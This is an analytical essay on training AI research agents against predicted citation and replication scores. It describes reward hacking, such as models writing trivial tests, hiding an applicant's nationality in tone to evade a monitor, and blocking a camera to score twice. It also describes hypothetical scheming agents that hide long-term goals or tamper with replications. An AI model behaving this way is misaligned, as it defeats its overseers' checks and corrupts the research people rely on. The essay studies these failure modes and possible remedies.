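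Replication is harder to influence in this way, because a confident abstract has no effect on new data. The wording may not affect the forecast either. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, note that earlier machine-learning studies did not find that words such as "remarkable" or "unexpected" predicted replicability in new papers. They suggest that authors may avoid calling a result remarkable even when their colleagues think it is. A forecaster would then have to judge the claim itself, but an agent could still learn to make its claims look unremarkable.

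There is also a limit to what an agent can gain from a feature that takes no effort to add. Under GRPO, once all the ideas in a group claim untested results, as one of the ideas from Kale and colleagues' generator did, the claim no longer gives any of them an advantage. The damage continues if the agent can keep making larger claims, or if it writes the claim instead of running the experiment. Unsound papers can also mislead automated reviewers, so a full manuscript does not remove the risk.

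### Beyond the papers the predictor has seen

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need the true value of an agent's output at many stages of training, and collecting enough human judgements would be expensive. The classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used a large reward model in place of people. The team trained smaller reward models on the large model's preference labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large model peaked and then fell.

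Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The team fitted the large model's score with these curves:

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how much the first steps of optimisation help, and β describes how quickly errors offset that gain. Under selection, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data improved the results.

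In this experiment, optimising the predicted score helped at first and then hurt, so predicted scores can be useful as rewards if training stops at the right moment. That moment is hard to recognise because the score used for training does not show it. The experiment also tested only answers to ordinary instructions, and a model stood in for the true judge. Citation forecasts have other kinds of error, so their peak could come earlier or later.

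No published experiment appears to have traced such a curve for an agent trained on research forecasts. CycleResearcher comes closest. Human experts found its papers overrated, but they read none that it wrote before reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether training had passed the peak of the curve.

Li and Jacobson's 2026 comparison allows a rough estimate of how much a forecast's accuracy falls when it is used on one model's proposals. Across real arXiv papers, MIRAI's rank correlation with citations was about 0.6. In the comparison, GPT-5.4 preferred the proposals MIRAI selected to unselected ones 57% of the time, excluding ties. Under the bell-curve model, picking the best of 32 would produce that win rate if MIRAI's scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with GPT-5.4's judgements (plausible range roughly 0.02 to 0.23, given 300 trials).

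Part of that drop occurs because GPT-5.4's opinion is a different thing from a citation count. Another part occurs because the drafts' scores are closer together than those of the field's papers, and forecasts separate similar papers less easily than very different ones. If a forecast has a correlation of 0.6 across a whole field, and the scores of the agent's drafts vary only 30% as much as those of the field's papers, its correlation among the drafts is about 0.22, even if the forecast is just as accurate for each draft. So the correlation can fall sharply without the agent's work becoming strange.

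### How GRPO enlarges small differences

An agent's drafts usually become more alike during training, and errors in the forecast then matter more because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A group with scores between 0.61 and 0.76, the range of the bots' prices in Chakravorti and colleagues' markets, produces advantages as large as a group with scores between 0 and 1.

The table splits each reward into the draft's real quality and an independent forecasting error, assuming a large group of drafts. The spreads are invented.

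| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of real quality within a group | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Spread of forecasting errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of reward variance due to real quality | 80% | 4% |
| Typical advantage without the division | 1.12 | 0.51 |
| Typical advantage with the division | 1 | 1 |

Late in training, almost all of the variation in reward is error. The updates would then shrink by more than half, but the division keeps them the same size, so the errors affect the agent as strongly as real differences did earlier.

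Kale and colleagues use groups of four ideas. If three ideas are at level 2 and one is at level 3, the three each have an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth has an advantage of +1.73. The advantages are the same if three are at level 0 and one is at level 4, so a gap of one level counts as much as a gap of four.

The reward model's most common mistake is also a gap of exactly one level, which occurred on about 43% of the test papers. If all four ideas truly belong at the middle level, the reward model is as accurate on them as on the test papers, and its errors are independent, it would give all four the same level in only about 6% of groups. In the other 94%, errors alone would produce full-sized advantages.

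That figure is probably too high. The four ideas share a research goal, so a reward model that overrates the goal will overrate all four, which does no harm. Independent errors also tend to cancel over thousands of groups, because they push the agent in a different direction each time. But if the reward model consistently scores ideas with named components slightly higher than otherwise equal ideas, the error does not cancel, and the division turns it into a strong, repeated push towards named components.

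Dropping the division would slow learning on hard goals, where the differences between scores may be small but real. A developer could instead keep the division and ignore groups whose scores differ by less than the forecast's usual error.

### When one outcome improves and another does not

Even if the agent raised the real outcome along with the predicted one, it might still not produce better science. Besides replicability, SCORE measured several aspects of credibility, including reproducibility (whether repeating the original analysis on the original data gives the reported result) and robustness (whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result). In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared these measures across the program's claims.

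The three correlations between replicability, reproducibility and robustness were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because researchers chose claims for the robustness tests partly by whether they had reproduced. A discipline can score high on one measure and low on another. Economics had the lowest estimated replicability of any discipline, 0.43, but nearly the highest reproducibility, 0.70. Education had the highest replicability, 0.63, and the lowest reproducibility, 0.25, though the intervals around these estimates are wide.

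Human and machine predictions of replicability had a median correlation of 0.23 with the actual results, ranging from −0.10 to 0.47. By the formula for selection, using a forecast of that quality to pick the highest-rated of 100 drafts would improve replicability by about 0.58 standard deviations. The three repeatability measures were even more weakly related to other possible signs of credibility, with a median correlation of 0.08, ignoring sign. The Center for Open Science concludes that there are unlikely to be broadly applicable shortcuts for establishing whether research is valid and reliable.

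A single replication is an imprecise measure of whether a claim is true, and imprecise measurement weakens any correlation. But this can explain only part of the result. Even if half the variation in each measure were noise, an observed correlation of 0.08 would imply a true correlation of only 0.16.

Papers that are less likely to replicate may get more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined 80 papers from three replication projects, in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The 40 that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than the ones that replicated, or about 16 more per year. Papers that prediction-market traders thought less likely to replicate also had more citations. If this pattern holds, a developer who rewarded predicted citations would encourage claims that a forecaster would rate as less likely to replicate.

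Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they cannot test this because they have no data on rejected papers. Rejected papers matter for an agent too. A journal might, for example, receive 100 manuscripts, half of them interesting and half reliable, with no connection between the two, and reject only those that are neither.

| | Interesting | Dull |
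|---|---|---|
| Reliable manuscripts | 25 | 25 |
| Unreliable manuscripts | 25 | 25 |
| Published | 50 | 25 |
| Share of manuscripts that are reliable | 50% | 50% |
| Share of published papers that are reliable | 50% | 100% |

Among the published papers, the interesting ones are much less reliable, even though interest and reliability were unrelated before the journal selected papers. A negative correlation in the literature therefore doesn't prove that an agent must give up reliability to write interesting papers. But a predictor fitted to published papers would learn the correlation and apply it to drafts that no journal has filtered.

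Later work has cast doubt on the negative correlation. Carol Ting, in a message published in the blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), objects to dividing papers into two groups by the replication's p-value, because a non-significant replication does not show that the original finding is false. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report similar results with a continuous measure, the size of the replicated effect relative to the original, but that relationship is only marginally significant (P = 0.057). They also acknowledge that the citation gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone.

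Dougherty and Horne's sample is more than twice as large, with 190 replications, 80 of them successful. They found that citations did not usefully predict success. Their estimate implies that doubling a paper's citations is associated with 18% higher odds of replication, with an interval from about 1% lower to 40% higher. If anything, the direction is the opposite of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's. In a subset of 100 replications, findings that the replicators considered surprising were less likely to hold up, though the evidence was inconclusive. The field may also matter. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* finds that reproducible models had 3.4 more citations on average than the others in its 2013–2020 data. This shows that careful work can attract more citations, but it does not contradict the replication results because the study concerns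 reproducibility.

The evidence as a whole suggests that citations are a very poor indicator of replicability, but it is too weak to establish a negative correlation. For a developer, the difference between no correlation and a slightly negative one is small. Suppose predicted citations correlate at 0.6 with real citations, and real citations correlate at −0.08 with replicability. If predicted citations are related to replicability only through real ones, choosing the draft with the most predicted citations out of 100 would lower replicability by 0.12 standard deviations on average.

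The best objection to the fourth premise is that unrelated outcomes need not conflict. An agent rewarded for citations could in principle write papers that are as reliable as before. But an agent can run only a limited number of experiments per project, and it can use each one to check its main result or to look for a more striking one. If only looking for a more striking result raises the reward, training will discourage the checks, even though citations and reliability were unrelated in the human literature.

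Waiting for real citations would not correct this. Citations respond weakly to failed replications, so a false claim would keep most of its reward. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated that the failure reduced a paper's yearly citations by 14% on average, from 24.1 to 20.8. The effect grew over time, though other developments, such as criticism of the original methods, may have caused part of it. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* covers 98 articles and estimates a reduction of 5% to 9%, which is not significantly different from zero. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure. A larger analysis by Josefina Weinerova, part of FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, draws on a library of more than 1,000 replications but has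 no published results yet.

### Remedies

A developer can combine several forecasts in one reward. Suppose predicted citations and predicted replication are unrelated to each other and correlate with their real outcomes at 0.6 and 0.23. Choosing the best of 100 drafts by predicted citations alone raises citations by 1.5 standard deviations and leaves replicability unchanged. Choosing by the sum of the two scores raises citations by 1.06 standard deviations and replicability by 0.41.

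A sum also lets a very high citation forecast make up for a low replication forecast. Taking the lower of the two scores as the reward prevents this, but then the less accurate forecast may control much of the training. Some components of the reward do not have to be forecasts. An agent can rerun its own code or try alternative analyses before the episode ends, so a developer can reward reproducibility and robustness directly. In SCORE, 91% of the papers that shared both data and code reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% of those whose data researchers had to reconstruct from public sources. Rewarding these checks would remove some errors with little effort, but given the weak correlations in SCORE, it would not ensure that the findings replicate.

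Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, address errors that the models do not share. If k models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of c, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error to this fraction of a single model's:

c + (1 − c)/k

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 76% of a single model's, and no number of models can reduce it below 70%. Models fitted to the same citation records will probably share many errors, including a bias towards fashionable topics. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models in language-model training, but some forms survived because all the models made similar mistakes. A developer can still lower the reward when the models disagree, which discourages the agent from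 moving into areas where the predictions are unreliable.

Limits on drift keep the agent close to its starting model, and so to the kind of text on which the forecast was reasonably accurate. Kale and colleagues subtract a penalty equal to 0.01 times the KL divergence, which is light compared with advantages that are typically around 1. A heavier penalty would also prevent useful changes, because it depends only on how far the agent has moved. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, a KL penalty did not improve the true score that the model reached at a given distance from its starting point, and its effect resembled stopping early. Drift limits therefore make optimisation safer but slow improvement. They also don't correct errors that the forecast already makes on the starting model's work.

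Refitting the forecast on outcomes of the agent's own papers directly addresses the third premise, although those outcomes are slow to arrive. A few reviews may show that the forecast overrates the agent's papers by two points, but correcting a uniform error does not change the training under GRPO. Improving the training requires outcomes for several drafts written for the same prompt, so that refitting improves how the forecast ranks such drafts. The agent may also find new weaknesses in the forecast after each refit, and repeated refitting may affect which goal the agent acquires.

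Occasional real replications would help most where a developer can carry them out quickly, as with experiments that run entirely on a computer. Suppose the developer tests each piece of work with probability p, and Y is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it fails. The reward is then:

f(x) if nobody tests the work

f(x) + (Y − f(x))/p if somebody does

On average, this reward equals the true chance of replication, even if the forecast is wrong. Suppose the forecast is 0.7, the true chance is 0.4, and the developer tests one finding in 20. An untested finding earns 0.7, a successful replication earns 6.7, and a failure earns −13.3. The average reward is 0.4, so the agent gains nothing in the long run from work that merely looks replicable. Replication Markets increased the payoffs on tested claims for the same reason.

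These rare, large rewards make learning noisy, and a more accurate forecast reduces the noise because it needs smaller corrections. A developer who finds the corrections too disruptive can leave them out of the reward and use the replications only to decide when to stop training. With 100 replications at each stage of training, the standard error of the success rate is about five percentage points, so the developer would notice if the predicted rate rose from 50% to 80% while the real rate stayed at 50%.

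The developer should choose the findings at random, or at least give every finding a known chance of being tested. Scientists have good reason to focus instead on findings that others care about. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* simulates a system in which researchers do this by mainly replicating findings whose citation rates are in the top 10%. But if a developer tested only those findings, an agent could escape testing by making false claims that attract too few citations to reach the threshold.

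## Which goal the agent ends up with: the score, the forecast or the later outcome

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever caused it. An agent may earn a high predicted citation count because it cares about the score, because it has come to value the kind of paper that scores well, or because it wants people to cite its work. All three goals can produce the same papers during training but very different behaviour afterwards.

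An agent that wants a high score treats the paper as a means of getting one before the episode ends. An agent that values the kind of work the predictor rates highly pursues features such as a popular topic or a method with named components for their own sake, and can do so without knowing that a predictor exists. An agent that wants the later outcome cares about what happens to the paper over the following years. This is a beyond-episode goal, because those years come after the episode has ended and the agent has received its reward.

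*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) similarly distinguishes between models that seek reward within the episode, models that pursue the thing being rewarded without caring about reward itself, and models with goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith expects real systems to mix these motives.

### A chance to act after the score

Suppose an agent finishes a paper on a new training method. The predictor scores the paper, the training algorithm updates the agent, and the episode ends. The agent then gets an email account and a small budget, and nobody will score what it does from then on. It learns that the paper is public and that a laboratory is deciding which recent findings to replicate.

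| The agent's goal | Promoting the paper | Influencing the replication |
|---|---|---|
| A high score | Does nothing, because the score is final | Does nothing |
| The favoured kind of work | Does little, but may start another paper like it | Does little |
| Many citations | Writes to researchers, advertises the paper and asks other agents to cite it | Welcomes a test that would bring publicity and discourages one that might fail |
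| A successful replication | Promotes the paper if that would attract sympathetic replicators | Shares code and data, but may also steer the laboratory towards an easy test or interfere with the result |

An agent whose goal is citations would promote a false finding as readily as a true one. If its goal is instead a successful replication, it at least has a reason to get the finding right before it submits the paper. Once the paper is out, though, the agent can pursue that goal either by helping the replicating laboratory run a good test or by tampering with the test.

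### Why a predicted reward might keep goals short

Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. If a developer used real citation counts after two years as the reward, that period would last at least two years, and promoting the paper would increase the agent's reward. With a predicted outcome, the period ends when the predictor gives its score. Nothing the agent then does with its email account to promote the paper can change the update, so training never reinforces it.

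A beyond-episode goal can also reduce the agent's reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. Training would penalise that choice even if the letter made an eventual solution more likely. Similarly, a research agent that spent its last hours planning a publicity campaign would have less time for experiments. But the penalty depends on the predictor's input. Scientific Judge receives only a title and an abstract, so its score might not reflect the missing experiments.

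An agent that wants citations also loses reward when it correctly disagrees with the predictor. Suppose the predictor gives one draft 0.7 and another 0.5, but the agent correctly believes that researchers would cite the second draft more. It submits the second draft and scores lower than an agent that wants the score. Developers could add to this pressure by deliberately giving agents chances to trade score for citations during training and penalising those that do. Carlsmith suggests this kind of training but warns that it works best before a model understands how its training works. After that, a model with a long-term goal may refuse the trade to hide the goal.

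Short-term goals would make an agent safer in some ways. If seizing control of the reward process would take six months, an agent that cares only about its score in a one-week episode has no reason to start. Such an agent is also easier to test, because developers can offer it a high score for misconduct and see whether it accepts.

### Why it might produce long goals anyway

The argument from timing shows that training doesn't require the agent to care about later events, but not that training prevents it from caring. Carlsmith points out that goals don't have time limits by default. "Write a paper that researchers will cite" is a natural description of what the predictor rewards, and it refers to events that happen after the score. An agent that adopted this goal would need a further reason to stop caring about citations when the episode ended.

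Carlsmith also discusses developers who deliberately use short episodes to create long-term goals. They might want a model to maximise a company's profit over a year but have no time to train it on many year-long episodes, so they could reward each action by how much they expect it to raise profit. Predicted citations are a reward of this type. If the developers' assessments were accurate and hard to manipulate, a model that pursued profit could score as well as one that studied the assessors, or better, because it would spend no effort studying them. Today's citation predictors are not that accurate, and an agent can probably exploit their errors, so an agent that pursues the score or the favoured features may currently score higher.

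A forecast can also fail to determine which long-term goal the agent acquires. In Carlsmith's example, developers can tell that a model's actions will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether those actions will also harm outsiders. Likewise, a citation forecast may give the same score to an agent that wants to solve a problem, one that wants fame for its papers, and one that wants influence over the field.

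Better forecasts would weaken the argument from timing. Carlsmith notes that if a supervisor could predict an action's consequences perfectly, training on the predictions could produce the same updates as training on the consequences themselves. A perfect citation predictor would give a higher score to a paper that the agent was going to promote, so training would reinforce the promotion before it happened. Actual predictors have no access to the agent's plans, but the text they score can include promises. If the abstract says that the team will maintain a software library, the predictor may reasonably forecast more citations, and an agent that never meant to keep the promise would get the same reward.

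Finally, training may give the agent practice in reasoning about long-term consequences. Carlsmith suggests that a model with this practice already has many of the habits it would need to pursue a beyond-episode goal, though he considers parts of this argument speculative.

The main danger is that an agent with a beyond-episode goal might come to understand its training and write what the predictor scores highly, so that training leaves its goal intact and it can pursue that goal later. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it does this as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AI systems. A schemer would avoid the penalty for knowing better than the predictor, because it would submit the draft with the higher score regardless of its own judgment.

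Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Training changes a model in tiny steps, and extending its goal slightly further into the future may bring no extra reward at any step. He compares this with trying to make a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family care about the far future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain. He does not think this rules out scheming, because similar intuitions about gradual change have been wrong, such as the claim that eyes could not evolve.

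Carlsmith includes comments on a draft from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who disagrees with him about which candidates matter. Hubinger mainly compares a model that seeks human approval with one that deceives its trainers, and thinks it unrealistic that a model would value the intended goal through a direct internal representation. Carlsmith keeps a separate category for models that care about what people approve of, such as honesty, but not about the approval itself.

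For existing idea generators, such as Scientific Thinker, that middle possibility seems the most likely. The agent only has to write a title and an abstract, and it could do this well with a collection of habits about topics and wording. The task doesn't require it to represent the predictor or the years after publication. There is more reason to expect a long-term goal in an agent that plans whole projects and knows how it is trained. Even then, the developer could choose to aim for short-term goals instead. Carlsmith argues that models with such goals could do much useful research, including short experiments, bug-finding and papers that supervisors assess soon after the model writes them.

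### Replacing consequences with an overseer's foresight

An agent whose goal is limited to its own episode can still cheat within it by using an early step to make a later one look better. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking and propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) as a remedy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to maximise its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. For action a in situation s, MONA maximises only:

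rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

Suppose a research agent chooses a test set, runs its experiment and writes the paper. An easy test set will make the results look impressive.

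| | Easy test set | Demanding test set |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval of the choice | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score of the finished paper | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Credit for the choice under ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Credit for the choice under MONA | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training favours the easy test set even though the overseer disapproves of it, because the choice also gets credit for the paper's score. MONA favours the demanding test set, even if the overseer doesn't know that an easy one would inflate the score.

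Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

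In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, that model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's did not change.

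The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released results for a version with a neural network. The agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training, but never after training with MONA.

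An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a brilliant strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. A research agent might similarly have to give up an experiment whose value becomes clear only from the result. The team does not recommend MONA for current systems, because it considers monitoring sufficient for them, but proposes the method for future systems whose plans people may not understand.

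MONA also does nothing about cheating within a single step, because the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think a bad step is good. And MONA only removes an incentive, so a model that already has a long-term goal from another source may continue to pursue it.

### Does an outcome predictor count as an overseer?

Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from a reward model, a prediction market or even a whole research project, but not from the actual outcome of the agent's action. A predictor trained on old human-written papers meets this condition, because its score does not depend on what later happens to the agent's paper.

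How the developer applies the score also matters. An idea generator produces its proposal in one go and receives one score, so the proposal can count as a single step. Training it on predicted citations is already close to MONA, but all the overoptimisation can happen within that step. If an agent runs a whole project and training credits the finished paper's score to every earlier decision, the agent is rewarded for planning ahead within the project but not beyond publication. To use MONA, the developer would have to score each decision separately, before seeing the experiment's result. Current predictors rate ideas or papers, not individual research decisions.

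A larger difficulty is that a predictor can forecast an agent's success without judging how the agent achieves it. Farquhar and colleagues rank delegation to a more powerful predictor third for safety among six ways of constructing approval. They worry that traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the price without mentioning the cheating. Similarly, if exaggerated claims attract citations, an accurate citation predictor will give high scores to papers that make them. A human overseer who understood the exaggeration could refuse to approve it.

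Methods that use simulated or real outcomes rank lower. The team tried one of these in the loan setting by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using the result as approval. The model quickly learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned.

Only Heath's small pilot study has tested a range of learned overseers in Camera Dropbox. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails at its task has few opportunities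 to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

A citation predictor doesn't include a classifier for cheating, as this design does, but a developer could add one that looks for inflated claims or unsuitable tests. Heath also proposes scientific automation as a future test. An overseer who approved experiments for their statistical significance would again push the agent towards false discoveries, while one who checked only that the agent had followed a preregistered plan might prevent it from discovering anything.

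### When the developer refits the predictor

The argument that predicted rewards keep the agent's goals short-term assumes that nothing the agent does after scoring can affect a later reward. Refitting the predictor on the agent's own papers makes this assumption false. If the agent promotes a paper and this brings it more citations, the refitted predictor will learn that similar papers do well.

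Under GRPO, raising the scores of all the agent's papers equally would not affect training, but an agent can promote some papers and not others. If it promoted its benchmark studies but not its theoretical work, the refitted predictor would score benchmark ideas higher than theoretical ones for the same prompt, and training would then lead the agent to produce more benchmark studies. An agent with a lasting preference for benchmark studies could promote them to protect that preference from training.

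*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Suppose a certain kind of paper would receive 6 citations a year if nobody acted on the forecast, and each citation in the forecast leads to 0.4 extra real ones because the agent promotes highly rated papers harder. A forecast of 6 then produces 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 citations. The developer refits the predictor, and the new forecast of 8.4 produces 9.36. After further rounds the forecast settles at 10 and matches the actual count, but four of those ten citations exist only because of the forecast.

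*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the general rule for such refitting:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average error on data from D(θ(current))

Here θ stands for the predictor's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people use that predictor. A predictor is performatively stable if refitting it on the data its use produces leaves it unchanged, as with the forecast of 10. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues work out when repeated refitting converges to a stable point. In the example, it would not converge if each forecast citation produced one or more real ones.

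Neither property guarantees good research. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which the developer fits a model and the model's use changes the data. A developer who checked only whether forecasts matched citations would be satisfied even if the agent had made its own forecasts come true.

The papers whose outcomes a developer tracks may be especially misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that affect a sample, the wider population, or both. In its worst case, the sample appears to confirm the predictions while the population moves against them. This could happen if an agent promoted the papers in the developer's records while other researchers lost interest in that kind of work. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The more an agent's promotion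 determines its citations, the less those citations reveal about its papers.

Whether an agent would learn to give up some reward now for more later depends on the training algorithm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing the data they will receive. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Promoting an old paper in a way that harms the current one would involve a similar trade-off.

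A simple learner trained only on the current round's reward almost never learned to cooperate. It often learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated earlier scored higher, so the selection favoured them even though their own training ignored the future. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, led to 80–90% cooperation in three of five runs without this selection.

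GRPO probably resembles the simple learner in this respect, because it compares answers scored by the same predictor and gives no credit for earlier promotion. But if a developer trains several agents, refits the predictor on their papers, and keeps the agents that then score highest, that selection could favour promotion without anyone intending it.

Krueger and colleagues propose moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. This largely removed the problem in their simple tests but did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. For research agents, the equivalent would be to score each agent with a predictor fitted only to other agents' papers. The method assumes that the copies do not affect one another, but agents that publish in the same literature can cite and promote each other's work.

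Correcting rewards with occasional replications gives the agent a more direct incentive to influence the laboratory. If a developer tests one finding in 20 and adjusts the reward afterwards, turning a failed replication into a successful one raises the reward by 20 points. The episode, in Carlsmith's sense, then lasts until the replication is finished, so even an agent that wants only the score has a strong reason to interfere. Carlsmith also warns that editing rewards later could teach a model to care about keeping a stored number unchanged, which might give it a reason to seek control indefinitely. The developer can limit these risks by finishing the replications quickly and giving the agent no contact with the people or computers that carry them out.

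### What trained models attend to

Evidence from other kinds of task does not settle which goal to expect. The model that wrote trivial programming tests may have had a high score as its goal, or it may have acquired a habit that earned one. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that the model would have gained by mentioning nationality openly, but it continued to hide the information in its tone. This result counts against the simplest picture of a score-seeking model. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which limited what it tried.

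Even clear signs that a model was aiming for a high score during a task would not show what it would do once the score was final. No published experiment appears to have tested this in agents trained on predicted research outcomes. Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues compared the ideas their agents wrote before and after training, but gave the agents nothing to do after the ideas were scored.
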